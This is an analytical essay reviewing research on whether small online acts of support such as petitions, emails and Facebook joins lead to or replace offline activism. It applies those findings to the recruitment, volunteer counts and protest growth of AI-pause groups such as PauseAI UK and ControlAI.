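Malcolm Gladwell made a different argument in a *New Yorker* essay in October 2010. Common Dreams' *Is Social Networking Useless for Social Change?* (2010) summarizes his argument that movements need strong ties among their members and a hierarchical organization to impose change on powerful opponents, while social networks offer weak ties and no chain of command. Waging Nonviolence's *Malcolm Gladwell, digital activists, and what the two are missing* (2010) adds his point that online activism carries little risk. Gladwell's main example was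 the lunch-counter sit-ins of 1960, in which Black students in the American South sat down at segregated counters and refused to leave. The first sit-in began with a few close friends at one college, and it is much harder to back out of something frightening when your friends are going.

This is a good argument against relying on a Discord server alone, but a weaker one against using a server to find people, because strangers who meet there can become friends. PauseAI's paid executive team and the small volunteer teams of Humans in Control also supply some of the hierarchy and personal ties that Gladwell thought online networks lacked.

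The critique combines three claims:

- Small acts replace larger ones.
- People who support a cause online are mostly uncommitted.
- Cheap signals carry no weight with people in power.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. For example, most of a group's online supporters might be uncommitted even if clicking never discouraged anyone from doing more. The claim about low-effort signals depends on how lawmakers' offices treat their mail, which experiments on supporters can't show.

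Utne Reader's *Liking Social Justice* gives an example for each side. In 2009 a Danish psychologist started a Facebook group against dismantling a Copenhagen fountain, though nobody had planned to dismantle it. The group had 28,000 members within a week. A year earlier, a Facebook group against the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla force, got hundreds of thousands of people to march in almost 200 cities. People joined both groups with the same click, so a member count alone is very weak evidence of what the members will do.

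### Licensing and consistency

A token act is a small act of support that takes almost no effort, such as a like, a share or a signature. Psychologists have two theories about how a token act affects the person who performs it.

According to the first theory, moral licensing, people who have done something good feel excused from doing more. Lee and Hsieh (2013), in *Does Slacktivism Hurt Activism?*, describe two versions. In one, good deeds are like deposits in a bank account, which people can draw on later when they behave less well. In the other, a good deed shows that someone is a good person, so a later lapse doesn't seem to count against them. In one experiment they review, people who had just written about themselves in flattering words gave less to charity than people who had used unflattering ones.

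The second theory is that people dislike acting inconsistently, so someone who has signed a petition starts to see themselves as a supporter and behaves like one. Salespeople and fundraisers rely on this when they make a small request before a larger one, a method known as the foot-in-the-door technique.

Suppose someone emails their MP about superintelligence on Monday, and on Thursday a pause group invites them to a local meeting. Licensing predicts that they will feel they have already done their bit and skip the meeting, while consistency predicts that they will see themselves as someone who does something about AI and go. Both probably happen to some people. Organizers need to know which is more common and whether they can shift the balance.

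Lee and Hsieh expected the answer to depend on whether the two requests served the same cause. Turning down a second request feels more hypocritical, and is therefore harder, when it serves a cause one has just endorsed than when it serves an unrelated one.

### Gun petitions and donations

To test this, Lee and Hsieh recruited 932 Americans online in the summer of 2012, shortly after a mass shooting at a cinema in Aurora, Colorado. They dropped 173 who had answered carelessly or too fast, which left 759. Each participant read a real petition on the White House's website that matched their view, for or against a ban on assault rifles. The researchers invited about two-thirds of them, chosen at random, to sign it.

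Every participant then had a one-in-ten chance of winning a $5 bonus, and decided how much of it to give away if they won. Half could give to a campaign group on their own side of the gun debate, and half to an unrelated education charity. These are the shares who gave anything. The last row combines the signers and the decliners:

| Group | Gave to the gun group | Gave to the education charity |
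|---|---|---|
| Not asked to sign | 46.5% | 58.6% |
| Asked, and signed | 62.9% | 63.5% |
| Asked, and declined | 41.7% | 54.8% |
| Everyone who was asked | 55.3% | 60.1% |

Signers were clearly more likely to give to the gun group than people who had not been asked to sign, as consistency predicts. They were no less likely to give to the education charity, so there was no sign of licensing there either.

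However, the people whom the researchers randomly asked to sign could choose whether to do so. People who sign a petition about guns probably care more about the issue and might have given more anyway. Lee and Hsieh adjusted for age, sex, education, past giving and the strength of people's attitudes, and still found that signing nearly doubled the odds of donating. But it is difficult to adjust for everything that influences whether someone signs.

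Comparing everyone who was asked to sign with everyone who wasn't avoids this problem. If signing had only sorted keen people from less keen ones, the two groups would have given at the same rate. Instead, 55.3% of those asked gave to the gun group, against 46.5% of the others. That gap is about half as large as the one between signers and people not asked. If asking had no effect, a gap that large would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

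Asking people to sign the petition had more effect on the amounts they donated. Across both charities, and including people who gave nothing, the average donation rose from $0.98 to $1.25, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The averages in the paper imply a rise of about 29 cents for the gun group and 26 cents for the education charity. The second increase is hard to explain with the consistency theory, because signing a petition about guns gives people no reason to see themselves as supporters of children's reading. Guilt about not signing may be part of the explanation. Among people who gave to the education charity, those who had declined to sign gave about 30% more than those who hadn't been asked.

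The experiment doesn't support the fear that asking people to sign a petition makes them less generous. It is weaker evidence about whether they will do anything demanding. The participants were deciding about a bonus with an expected value of 50 cents, and Lee and Hsieh suspect that the stakes were too low to tempt anyone into using an excuse. They also asked how likely people were to take part in ten kinds of civic action. Signers were more willing to sign further petitions and write to the government, but no more or less willing to attend a protest.

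A Singaporean experiment with higher stakes found the opposite. Participants decided how much of a S$10 payment (roughly US$7 or $8) to give to the cause they cared about most. Nanyang Technological University's *Signing online petitions dampens donations* reports that those who had signed an online petition were half as likely to donate as those who hadn't. The difference in stakes may explain the conflicting results, since people have more use for an excuse when a request is more demanding. That would be bad news for pause groups, which later ask people to give up evenings and weekends.

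### Acts that other people can see

Another explanation is that some token acts are public. In *The Nature of Slacktivism*, Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014) start from the idea that people help both to look good to others and to live up to their own values. A public token act satisfies the wish to look good, which leaves less reason to do more. When nobody else sees the act, people are more likely to conclude that they care about the cause.

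They tested this in a series of field and laboratory experiments. In one, researchers on a university campus gave some people a free poppy, the emblem Canadians wear in November to honor their war dead, to wear where everyone could see it. They gave others a poppy in an envelope and a third group nothing. A little further on, someone asked them all to donate to veterans. The people with a poppy in an envelope gave more than those wearing one, who gave about as much as people who had received nothing. The public gesture therefore didn't measurably reduce giving, but it also didn't produce the increase seen with the private one.

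People often overlook this last comparison when they cite the study as proof that slacktivism does harm. Kristofferson and colleagues also report that the difference between public and private acts depends on how closely people's values match the cause and how connected to it they feel. Posting publicly about a pause group therefore probably doesn't make its most convinced supporters less likely to help in other ways.

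Newer evidence also suggests that the audience matters. In 2025, Amanda Rotella and colleagues published a meta-analysis of more than a hundred experiments on moral licensing, few of them about politics. The average effect was small. Licensing was about 0.6 standard deviations, a fairly large effect in psychology, when someone had observed the first good deed, and below 0.2 when nobody had. If that holds for campaigns, an email that only an MP's office will read should do little to discourage people from doing more.

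### Supportive comments on a website

The best evidence for replacement comes from Schumann and Klein (2015), in *Substitute or stepping stone?*, who ran three experiments with Belgian students. In the first two, students answered questions about the environment, were told that they belonged to an environmental group that shared their views, and read its website. The researchers, who had invented the group, told a random half of the students to write a comment of support that other members would see. They then asked all the students to rate, from 1 to 7, how willing they were to represent the group at a panel discussion about a planned highway.

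| Experiment | Students | Wrote no comment | Wrote a comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 76 | 4.78 | 4.08 |
| Second | 59 | 4.28 | 3.56 |

Writing the comment lowered willingness by about 0.7 points both times. Participants were randomly assigned to write one, so this comparison avoids the selection problem in Lee and Hsieh's comparison of signers with other people.

The students who wrote a comment did not feel better about themselves than the others, which is evidence against the common view that slacktivism makes people feel good about themselves. They felt less responsible for supporting the group offline and found it less important to contribute further to its success. Schumann and Klein conclude that people regard a comment as a real contribution. If they are right, people stop because they think they have already helped, and the obvious remedy is to tell them how much remains to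 be done.

The third experiment tested something close to that. All 48 students wrote a comment. Half then read that their comment had secured the group's future and that the nature reserve the group wanted could now go ahead. The other half read that the comment alone was not enough. This second half were more willing to join a demonstration (4.86 against 3.66) and about four times as likely to sign a paper petition. Signing the petition was the only real action that any of the three experiments measured.

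These samples are small. A study needs about 130 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the first two experiments. Both results only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and results like that often shrink or disappear when someone repeats the study with more people. The students were mostly young women taking part for course credit, and they had first heard of the group a few minutes earlier.

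The task may matter even more, because these students wrote a comment on a researcher's instructions. People learn something about themselves when they choose to sign a petition, but not when they do as they are told, so the consistency effect had little chance to appear. People who use a pause group's action tools choose to do so, like the petition signers in Lee and Hsieh's study.

All of these experiments also measured the next act within minutes or hours, whereas a campaign may wait weeks before asking again. Schumann and Klein expect the effect they found to wear off, since a need that people have satisfied can return. If so, a group that leaves time between requests runs less risk that one act will replace the next, though people also have longer to forget about the campaign.

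### Save Darfur and the people who only joined

The figures on commitment come from a much larger group, the Facebook page of Save Darfur, an American campaign against mass killing in western Sudan. The page became one of the largest activist communities online. *The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) uses its complete records from May 2007 to January 2010, which include when each member joined, who recruited whom, and how much each member donated.

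The page had 1,174,612 members by the end, and they had given $90,776, or less than 8 cents each. Lewis and colleagues looked separately at members who had joined at least 300 days before the records ended, so that everyone counted had enough time to act. Of these, 99.76% had never donated through the page and 72% had never recruited anyone. Donors gave $29 on average, about as much as people give offline, and nearly all gave only once.

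Lewis and colleagues do not think people were simply unwilling to give to this cause. Appeals by post typically get donations from 2% to 8% of recipients, compared with 0.24% of the Facebook members, and Save Darfur itself raised more than $1 million by post in a single year. The comparison isn't quite fair, because charities choose whom to write to and every letter is a direct request for money, while people could join the Facebook page without being asked for anything. But the gap is so wide that a fairer comparison would probably still show one.

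The page relied heavily on a small minority of members for recruitment and fundraising. The most active recruiter brought in 1,196 people. Without the most influential 1% of members and everyone they had recruited directly or indirectly, the page would have had 63% fewer members and raised 47% less money. Members who had found the page on their own were far more likely to donate than those who had been invited. The page became less active as it grew, with later members recruiting and donating less.

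Gladwell's claim about uncommitted supporters therefore holds up well for the typical member. But 28% of members, or about 300,000 people, did recruit at least one other person, which would be a very good result for a pause group.

The records can't show whether joining the page replaced other support for the campaign. Some members may have donated by post or gone to rallies, but Lewis and colleagues had no information about what they did elsewhere. They also couldn't know what members would have done without Facebook. Most would probably have done nothing for Darfur, in which case the page took very little support away from the campaign.

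### Karpf's answer

David Karpf (2010) answered much of this in *Online Political Mobilization from the Advocacy Group's Perspective*, before the Darfur figures appeared. Karpf, who studies American advocacy groups, considers mass emails from the point of view of the people who send them out. Groups asked their supporters to post preprinted cards and sign photocopied petitions long before the internet, and he calls the online versions "a difference-of-degree rather than a difference-in-kind". He also thinks it is a mistake to judge an email campaign as if it were all a group did, because groups combine these campaigns with other tactics.

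In an interview with The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters, Karpf said that critics of online petitions rely on a "false dichotomy", because paper petitions didn't necessarily change the world either. Petitions now spread differently, and groups can use the lists of signers in new ways. A group can write to everyone who signed, see who responds and ask those people for something harder. Someone who goes from a petition to a phone call to a meeting has shown more interest at each step, and the group has spent little on the people who dropped out.

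The average supporter hardly matters for this purpose. If only 0.24% of ControlAI's 200,000 subscribers were willing to do something demanding, that would be 480 people, more than four times the number of volunteers PauseAI counted on its website. Finding all 480 would make a campaign much stronger, even though critics could truthfully say that over 99% of its list had done nothing more.

The uncommitted majority may also be useful even if they never do more. *Is Slacktivism Underrated?* cites research by Barberá and colleagues, which found that slacktivists contribute little individually but together rival the contribution of a movement's core. This is plausible for spreading a message, since a thousand people sharing a post once can reach further than ten people sharing it daily, but less plausible for work like running a chapter, which can't be divided into ten-second tasks.

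Karpf's answer holds only if somebody follows up, because a list of 480 willing people is of little use if nobody finds out who they are. Few people on the Darfur page took the next step on their own, and PauseAI is short of volunteers to welcome newcomers.

### Why surveys don't settle the matter

Defenders of online activism often point out that people who click also do more offline. In a survey of 2,000 Americans that Lee and Hsieh cite, people who supported causes on social media were twice as likely as others to volunteer. Projects21's *It's More Than Just a Click* (2015) also links clicking to commitment and offline action among Greenpeace supporters. Clickers can therefore be more active in a survey and less willing to act in an experiment, and both findings can be correct.

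People who click for a cause may be more likely to march for it even if clicking has no effect on marching, because people who care about a cause tend to do more of everything. Suppose a town has 100 people who are keen on a cause and 900 who are lukewarm. Of the keen people, 80% click and 40% march. Of the lukewarm, 10% click and 1% march. If clicking has no effect on marching, about 19% of the clickers march, against 2% of everybody else. Someone who surveyed the town would find that clickers are about ten times as likely to march, and could wrongly conclude that clicking leads to marching.

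Now suppose that clicking puts off a quarter of the keen clickers who would otherwise have marched. About 15% of clickers still march, more than seven times the rate among other people. Clicking would have to put off more than nine in ten of these would-be marchers before the survey showed no relationship. A positive correlation can therefore rule out a very large replacement effect, but not a much smaller one that a campaign would still want to know about.

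Cause and effect can also run the other way. Someone who goes to a march with a friend may follow the group online that evening, and a survey the next week would record that they did both.

Surveys of the same people over several years can deal with some of this, because they show whether social media use or participation came first. Shelley Boulianne's 2015 meta-analysis combined 36 studies of the relationship between the two. More than 80% of the estimates were positive, but only about half were statistically significant. Studies that followed people over time were less likely to find a clear positive relationship than one-off surveys, which suggests that part of the correlation comes from keen people doing more of everything. Her 2020 meta-analysis covered more than 300 studies from two decades and found that the relationship had grown stronger. This may be partly because so much participation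 now takes place online, where heavy users of digital media are more likely to come across it.

These meta-analyses cover digital media use in general, including reading the news, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a single signature. But they make it hard to believe Morozov's larger fear, that the internet would draw people away from activism on a large scale. Henrik Serup Christensen similarly saw no evidence in an earlier literature review, reported by RFE/RL, that internet campaigns were replacing offline participation, though he found it hard to say whether they influenced political decisions.

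A simple explanation, from Open Society Foundations' *Five Reasons Not to Use the Word Slacktivism*, is that hardly anyone chooses between a petition and a rally. Active people do both, and inactive people would never have gone to the rally. This fits the pause groups fairly well, since most of their supporters had never campaigned for anything and had no activism to give up. But those supporters also show that inactive people sometimes become active. A pause group should worry most about people who are about to become active, and there are probably too few of them for a national survey to detect.

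### What pause groups could do differently

The experiments disagree about whether a small act increases or reduces further action on average, but they agree more about which conditions matter. A token act seems less likely to replace further action when it is private and voluntary, when the next request serves the same cause, and when people know that more remains to be done. Emailing a lawmaker through an action tool is already private and voluntary. The groups control the other two conditions through what they say and ask for next.

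They don't always use that control well. PauseAI and ControlAI both advertise small tasks as highly effective. Such claims may persuade more people to do the tasks, but they resemble the feedback that made Schumann and Klein's students less willing to demonstrate. A group could keep the encouragement on the page that invites people to email their lawmakers, then explain on the page they see afterward that one email rarely changes a lawmaker's position and that a constituent who visits in person gets far more attention.

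The order of requests may matter too. After someone sends a message, the Center for AI Safety offers a ready-made post for social media, which makes a private act public just when the person might be willing to do more. The Singaporean researchers suggest asking for a donation first and inviting people to share it afterward. A pause group could likewise invite people to a local meeting before offering them anything to post. But posts also bring in new people, and if each one attracts several supporters, the group may do better by accepting some loss of commitment among those who post.

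Acting in front of fellow supporters could differ from acting in front of friends and strangers. Schumann and Klein suggest that people who write comments among other members of a group may feel a stronger sense of belonging and stay involved. They didn't test this, but it is a point in favor of the PauseAI Discord sessions where volunteers wrote to their MPs together.

All of this advice is based on studies of guns, war veterans and the environment, and supporters of a pause may behave differently. Most people have held their views on guns for years, while someone who learned about superintelligence from a video last week has a much less settled opinion. A first small act might therefore do more to make them a supporter, or they might more easily decide that one email was enough.

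The groups could test this themselves, and they have far more people to study than any of these researchers except Lewis and colleagues. ControlAI has roughly 50,000 British subscribers. It could pick 16,000 at random, ask only half of them to write to their MP, then invite all 16,000 to a local event a month later. If 1% of people normally accept such an invitation, a test of this size would have at least an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5% or a fall to 0.5%. ControlAI would have to compare everyone it had asked with everyone it hadn't, whether or not they wrote, because those who wrote may have been keener to begin with. At most, a few thousand emails to MPs would go unsent, and probably far fewer, since most subscribers don't write when asked.

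## From online sign-up to volunteering and marching

No pause group seems to have published a test of this kind, so the best evidence of what online supporters do next comes from the groups' own counts of volunteers and marchers. Most are rough, and they rarely track the same people from one step to the next. Britain has the most complete figures, because PauseAI UK has held protests in London since 2023 and Joseph Miller has publicly answered detailed questions about them.

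### Volunteers and marchers in Britain

In the first half of 2026, Miller estimated that about 20 people gave PauseAI UK more than three hours a month behind the scenes, not counting time at events. Perhaps 100 would fairly reliably come to an event or join an activity when asked. If the 20 are among the 100, about one in five reliable participants also does regular work behind the scenes.

Twenty people giving three hours each would contribute 60 hours a month, less than half of one full-time job. The true total must be higher, since several volunteers have taken on substantial responsibilities. Still, a single full-time volunteer gives about 160 hours a month, as much as 50 people giving the three-hour minimum, so even one can add a great deal to a chapter this small.

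Attendance estimates for the joint march on 28 February 2026 vary widely. PauseAI (2026) announced more than 300 people, while its partner, Pull the Plug, estimated 500. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), a volunteer recalled marching with "thousands". Miller says his counts usually give the largest number present at one time, and that this march was too big for anyone to see everybody at once. If Pull the Plug counted everyone who joined at any point, its figure and PauseAI's could both be right, but it is hard to see how "thousands" could be.

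It is just as uncertain how much of the crowd each organizer brought. Miller says that PauseAI had more sign-ups and that many people came for both groups, while one attendee guessed that most marchers came through Pull the Plug. Miller was better placed to know, but he also had a reason to overstate PauseAI's share. About three weeks before the march, PauseAI's registration page listed 92 people as going. The final number is not public, so nobody outside the chapter can calculate what share of registrants turned up. PauseAI UK could measure this at the next march by ticking off registrants' names as they arrive.

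Far more people signed up in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic; Foot's report put the number in the "tens of thousands". Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the march of 21 November at around 1,000 people and reported that PauseAI called it its largest rally to date. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, at most 5% of the new supporters marched, even if every marcher had signed up in September. The real share must be lower, because some marchers had joined earlier or never signed up at all.

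A low percentage would not necessarily be a failure. Many of the new supporters probably live too far from London to come for an afternoon, and people can join a campaign without intending to march. If only 1% of 20,000 people became reliable participants, that would be 200, twice as many as the chapter had before.

Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema measured each step from sympathy to attendance by interviewing people in a town near Amsterdam before and after a demonstration against nuclear missiles in The Hague in October 1983. About three-quarters of the sample sympathized with the peace movement, the campaign had reached 59%, 10% intended to go, and 4% went. About one in six of the people reached therefore intended to go, and about four in ten of those went. The sample was small, but its 4% turnout was close to the national rate, since the demonstration drew around 550,000 people, about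 4% of the Dutch population.

The largest loss came between hearing about the demonstration and deciding to go, and the pause groups probably lose most people at the same stage. In July 2026, Sloan marched through San Francisco with a crowd "in the low hundreds", past a stadium during a baseball game. Sloan supposed that most of the fans inside agreed more with the marchers than with the AI companies. Many of them had probably never heard of the march, and those who had might still have preferred to watch the game.

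### The claim that protests double every seven months

*One year of PauseAI UK* called the growth of the chapter's protests "(very) roughly exponential", with attendance doubling about every seven months. The claim supports one of the chapter's two hopeful scenarios. In it, protests keep growing as AI improves, until a serious but survivable AI disaster brings a million people to Westminster and the prime minister agrees to open negotiations for a global pause.

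Michaël Trazzi checked the arithmetic in a comment. At that rate, 300 marchers in February 2026 would become about 600 by October and roughly 10,000 by early 2029. Reaching a million through doubling alone would take nearly 12 doublings, or until about the end of 2032. For the scenario to happen this decade, almost all the marchers would therefore have to join because of the disaster.

Trazzi gave the scenario a chance of about 0.5%. He multiplied a 50% chance that the doubling continues by a 10% chance of a disaster that serves as a warning and a 10% chance that the government responds. Miller objected that the last two are closely linked, since a government is much more likely to respond after a disaster. He put the chance of such a disaster at 30% and called the chance of a response after one "fairly high". If that means 50%, the result rises to 7.5%, 15 times Trazzi's figure. With so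 much room for disagreement, the calculation is mainly useful for showing which guesses matter.

Trazzi also pointed out that a protest in February 2025 had been unusually small and that the February 2026 march was a joint event, so counting all 300 people as PauseAI's exaggerates its growth. Miller accepted that these comments were "basically valid" and said he hadn't meant seven months as a precise figure. He thought 150 was a slight underestimate of PauseAI's share of the march, and said that sign-ups, which cover only PauseAI's supporters, had followed a similar trend.

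The November march gives the claim a further test. If 300 people doubled every seven months from the end of February, about 710 would have marched on 21 November. Anadolu Ajansı's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* described hundreds of people walking from the BBC to Downing Street, which could mean fewer than 710 or slightly more. PauseAI's figure of about 1,000 is well above the prediction. The doubling time depends heavily on which counts one compares:

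| First count | Second count | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 people in 2023 | 300 in February 2026 | About 4 months |
| 150 in February 2026 (half of the joint march) | 1,000 in November 2026 | Just over 3 months |
| 300 in February 2026 | 1,000 in November 2026 | 5 months |
| 500 in February 2026 | 1,000 in November 2026 | Nearly 9 months |
| 300 in February 2026 | 500 in November 2026 (one reading of "hundreds") | About 12 months |

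By all of these comparisons, the protests are clearly much larger than they were. But a doubling time of between three and twelve months is too wide a range to help much with planning. Growth at those rates from 1,000 people in November 2026 would produce a march of anywhere from 2,000 to 16,000 a year later.

Growth between February and November was also uneven. Miller told Foot in September that the chapter had grown steadily for three years, "And then suddenly last week it has all completely changed." Coxon's warning was not new, as Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, but this time it spread far beyond the people who usually follow the subject, and PauseAI can't count on a similar event every seven months.

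Miller said the February 2025 protest was small because he had been busy and had put far less work into it than into the others. Attendance, he said, is "always strongly correlated with the work spent organising". If so, the trend in attendance partly reflects how much work the chapter can do. Miller largely ran the chapter alone in early 2025, and a year later he had a deputy director and several highly dedicated volunteers.

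The chapter expects to grow mainly because of progress in AI. It pictures the amount of evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI as a bell curve, with more people passing their threshold as AI improves. AI progress and organizing are both plausible explanations for growth, but a group would plan differently for each. It mainly needs to be ready for the crowds if AI progress brings them, but it needs to hire people early if growth depends on organizing, because the crowds won't come otherwise.

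The bell curve doesn't imply a constant doubling time either. If AI progress moved the threshold by half a standard deviation each year, the share of people who worry might at first rise nearly fivefold in a year, from 0.13% to 0.62%. Later it would rise about threefold, from 2.3% to 6.7%, and later still it would less than double, from 31% to 50%. The growth rate would fall as concern spread, unless AI progress sped up enough to compensate.

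A thousand marchers are a tiny part of the British population, so the chapter won't run out of worried people to recruit soon. But concern and turnout can grow at very different rates. Surveys already find widespread worry about AI, and almost none of the people who report it have marched.

PauseAI UK's other hopeful scenario has 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about 20 in the constituency of each member of parliament (MP). Miller estimated a 20% chance of reaching that number before AI transforms society, or around 50% if the chapter had ten staff. He also loosened the definition of a dedicated volunteer to someone who gives five hours a month, including time at events. If the number doubled every seven months, reaching 10,000 would take just over five years from the 20 people behind the scenes (about nine doublings), or just under four years from the 100 reliable participants (fewer than seven).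 However, the chapter has published no earlier volunteer counts, so it isn't clear that the number has been doubling at all.

### One volunteer's path

The software developer who left his job to volunteer for PauseAI illustrates how online and offline steps can reinforce each other. Podcasts had worried him, but he did not act until he watched a recording of Connor Leahy's talk "The ASI Survival Handbook" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) on YouTube. He wrote that it convinced him "to finally get off my ass and do something" and gave him hope.

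Members of the Discord server welcomed him and invited him to online meetups, and the people he met at the Brussels conference persuaded him that he could make a difference. He had considered looking for a well-paid job and donating money, but thought he was unlikely to find one, partly because AI was replacing software developers. He also didn't think he could work in AI safety, but PauseAI needed people for tasks he could do, such as organizing, social media and outreach.

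Leahy had given the talk at PauseAI's first conference, a weekend event in London in June 2025 that trained about 60 volunteers. That event also inspired another attendee, Didier Coeurnelle, to initiate and fund the conference in Brussels. The London conference therefore led to both the video that brought the developer in and the event that persuaded him to stay, effects that its attendance figure doesn't measure.

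The developer told his story in support of PauseAI's appeal for funds. He was probably keen already, since he attended an international conference within weeks of joining the server. The conference may still have led him to commit full time rather than a few hours a week. One person's account can't show whether it did, but PauseAI could compare applicants who got a place at an oversubscribed conference with those who narrowly missed one.

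PauseAI UK recruits protesters through conferences. The group finds it much easier to get people to sign up for a conference or talk than for a protest, so it starts there and then invites them to register for a protest held around the same time. This should work better than inviting strangers straight to a march, since people at a conference can find others to go with.

A first protest can encourage people or put them off. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* describes its writer's mixed feelings after attending a first protest, the February march. Another newcomer first protested in front of the Capitol, during a PauseAI US conference in Washington in 2026, and left more willing to attend other protests, even though few passers-by paid attention. The conference also included sign-making, training and meetings with congressional staff, so the newcomer was protesting alongside people they were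 getting to know.

### Friends and repeated invitations

*Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an organizer's account, describes a lot of work on flyers and promotion. Still, it seemed to the organizer that virtually everyone who came had a personal connection. Many believed AI was likely to kill everyone, but had mostly stayed away from earlier protests, including PauseAI's. The organizer wasn't sure why they came this time, but thought timing and branding both played a part.

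Doug McAdam found something similar in a 1986 study of Freedom Summer. In 1964, civil rights groups recruited mostly white students from northern universities to register Black voters and teach in Mississippi. The work was dangerous, and three activists were murdered as the project began. McAdam found the original application forms and compared 720 people who went with 239 who were accepted but withdrew. The forms recorded what applicants believed and whom they knew before they learned how the summer would turn out.

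Those who went were about as committed to the cause as those who withdrew, but they belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work and had stronger ties to other participants. McAdam could measure these ties because the form asked applicants to list people the project should keep informed, and some listed other applicants. People with close friends on the project were much more likely to go.

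Friends may not explain all of the difference, since people already in activist circles may have been better prepared in other ways. A Saturday march in London also carries very little risk, so McAdam's findings are probably more relevant to later steps, such as leading a chapter or leaving a job, than to attending one march.

In an experiment in Hong Kong, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2021) offered to pay randomly chosen university students to help estimate the size of the crowd at a pro-democracy march, which gave them a financial incentive to attend. They varied how many students in the same subject and year received the offer. The offer made students more likely to attend the next year's march, when there was no payment, but only if enough of their classmates had also received it. A pause group might therefore get more lasting support from five friends who come together than from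 five strangers.

Damon Centola's research on what he calls complex contagion helps explain why. News can spread through a single contact because people only need to hear it once, but they usually need encouragement from several others before they do something costly, unfamiliar or embarrassing. In 2010, Centola tested a mild version of this with 1,528 people who joined an online health community. He gave each of them a few anonymous "health buddies", and they got an email whenever a buddy registered for a health forum.

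Centola randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of network. In the first, a person's buddies were often each other's buddies too, so a person could receive signals from several of them as they registered. In the second, random connections could carry a signal across the whole network quickly, but people were less likely to hear from several buddies. About 54% of people registered in the first network and 38% in the second, and registration spread about four times as fast in the first.

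Registering for a forum is far easier than marching, so the exact figures are a poor guide to protest turnout. But Centola's participants didn't know their buddies, which suggests that repeated encouragement can work even between strangers. A newcomer to a Discord group who sees four people from the same town say they are going to a march may be more likely to go than one who sees a single announcement with a thousand likes.

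PauseAI's leaders cite both McAdam and Centola in support of organizing through personal relationships. The London chapter could apply their findings with little effort. If each of its 100 reliable participants brought two friends who would not otherwise have come, they would make a crowd of 300, as many as marched in February by PauseAI's count. But supporters who met online may have few friends who care about AI, and those who do have such friends may all invite the same people.

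### What social networks can and can't do

The strongest evidence that online networks increase protest turnout comes from *Social Media and Protest Participation* (2020), in which Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova studied VK, Russia's largest social network. Protests broke out across Russia in December 2011 after a parliamentary election that many people thought the government had rigged. The researchers compared protest turnout in 625 cities with the number of VK users in each.

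Simply comparing cities would be misleading, because those with more young or politically active people might have had both more VK users and more protests. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, launched it among students at St Petersburg State University. Students who were there at the same time as him were among the first to join, and they spread it to friends in their home cities. Cities that happened to have sent more students to the university in those years therefore got a head start. The researchers used this head start to estimate VK's effect, accounting for how many students each city had sent a few years earlier and later.

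"Social Media and Protest Participation: Evidence From Russia" found that 10% more users of the social network VK in a city raised the chance of a protest by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. In a city where 500 people would have protested, that means about 95 more. Support for the government was, if anything, higher where more people used VK, so the network didn't seem to increase protests by turning people against the government. The paper concluded that VK made it easier for people who were already unhappy to coordinate.

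This fits the pause groups' situation fairly well, because many people already worry about AI but few know how to act on it. The effect appeared only in large cities, which may help explain why PauseAI's largest protests are in London. There were also fewer protests in cities whose users were more evenly split between VK and Facebook. PauseAI's local groups are divided among Discord, WhatsApp and other apps, so they may lose some of the benefit of being online unless their organizers repost announcements across them.

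VK had tens of millions of users, however, and the election gave people across Russia the same grievance in the same week. A pause group's server is much smaller, and its members usually have no such event to respond to, though September 2026 came closest.

In *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, Barberá and colleagues (2015) studied people on the edges of protest networks, using Twitter messages about the 2013 Gezi Park protests in Istanbul and two other waves of protest. They separated the core from the periphery by repeatedly removing the accounts with the fewest connections until only a dense group remained. In Istanbul, people whose location data placed them at the protests tended to be in the core, but the periphery's many small contributions together rivaled the core's in spreading messages.

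A pause group supporter who never leaves home may still pass the details of a march on to someone who goes. But the study measured how far messages could reach, and couldn't show how many people a peripheral user had brought to the park.

Zeynep Tufekci's *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) explains how a movement can draw a crowd quickly online but have few experienced organizers. Before the internet, a huge march took so much work that planners had to build a strong organization to hold one. The planners of the 1963 March on Washington spent months arranging transport, food and a sound system for about 250,000 people. In the process, they learned to make decisions and settle disputes together, skills they could use again. Online tools let a movement skip most of that work and reach the same size within days.

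Tufekci argues that such movements often get stuck when they have to change tactics or negotiate. At Gezi Park, where she did part of her research, the protesters ran a library, a clinic and kitchens with little formal leadership. But when the government offered talks, they had no representative whom they all accepted, and the government largely chose whom to meet. The size of a crowd is therefore weaker evidence of a movement's strength than it used to be.

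PauseAI has avoided part of this problem. It has a single demand, named leaders and a paid team, and Miller's remark about work and attendance suggests that its marches still reflect real organizing. In the surge of September 2026, however, supporters arrived much faster than the group could train them. PauseAI's leaders had prepared for what Mark and Paul Engler, in *This Is an Uprising* (2016), call a "moment of the whirlwind", when a sudden event brings in far more people than a movement normally has. Months beforehand, the leaders argued that a movement can use such a moment only if it already has enough capacity, which by their own account PauseAI did not have.

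The November march was a reasonable result in those circumstances. In the spring, the chapter had aimed for a protest at least twice the size of February's, or about 600 people by its own count. If around 1,000 came, the chapter beat that goal, apparently without Pull the Plug as a joint organizer. Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion held their own march two weeks later, on 5 December, which drew hundreds, according to Mills. Nobody has reported how many people went to both, or how many of the November marchers have done anything since.

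### Local chapters and the day of action

The newest attempts to turn online supporters into local volunteers are in the United States, and there is little evidence yet of how well they work. ControlAI doesn't appear to have published how many of its Citizens Chapters are active, how many people attend or what they have done. It is unusually well placed to measure conversion, because it could check how many people who sent a message through its tools later joined a chapter.

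Humans in Control doesn't appear to have published results for "AI Reality Check", its day of action on 14 November 2026. The number of presentations given that day would show how many volunteers were willing to run an event. The number of people who then joined a team would be more informative, especially because the group's snowflake model depends on volunteers recruiting others. A talk to 15 people that produced two new team members would help the group more than a talk to a full hall that produced none.

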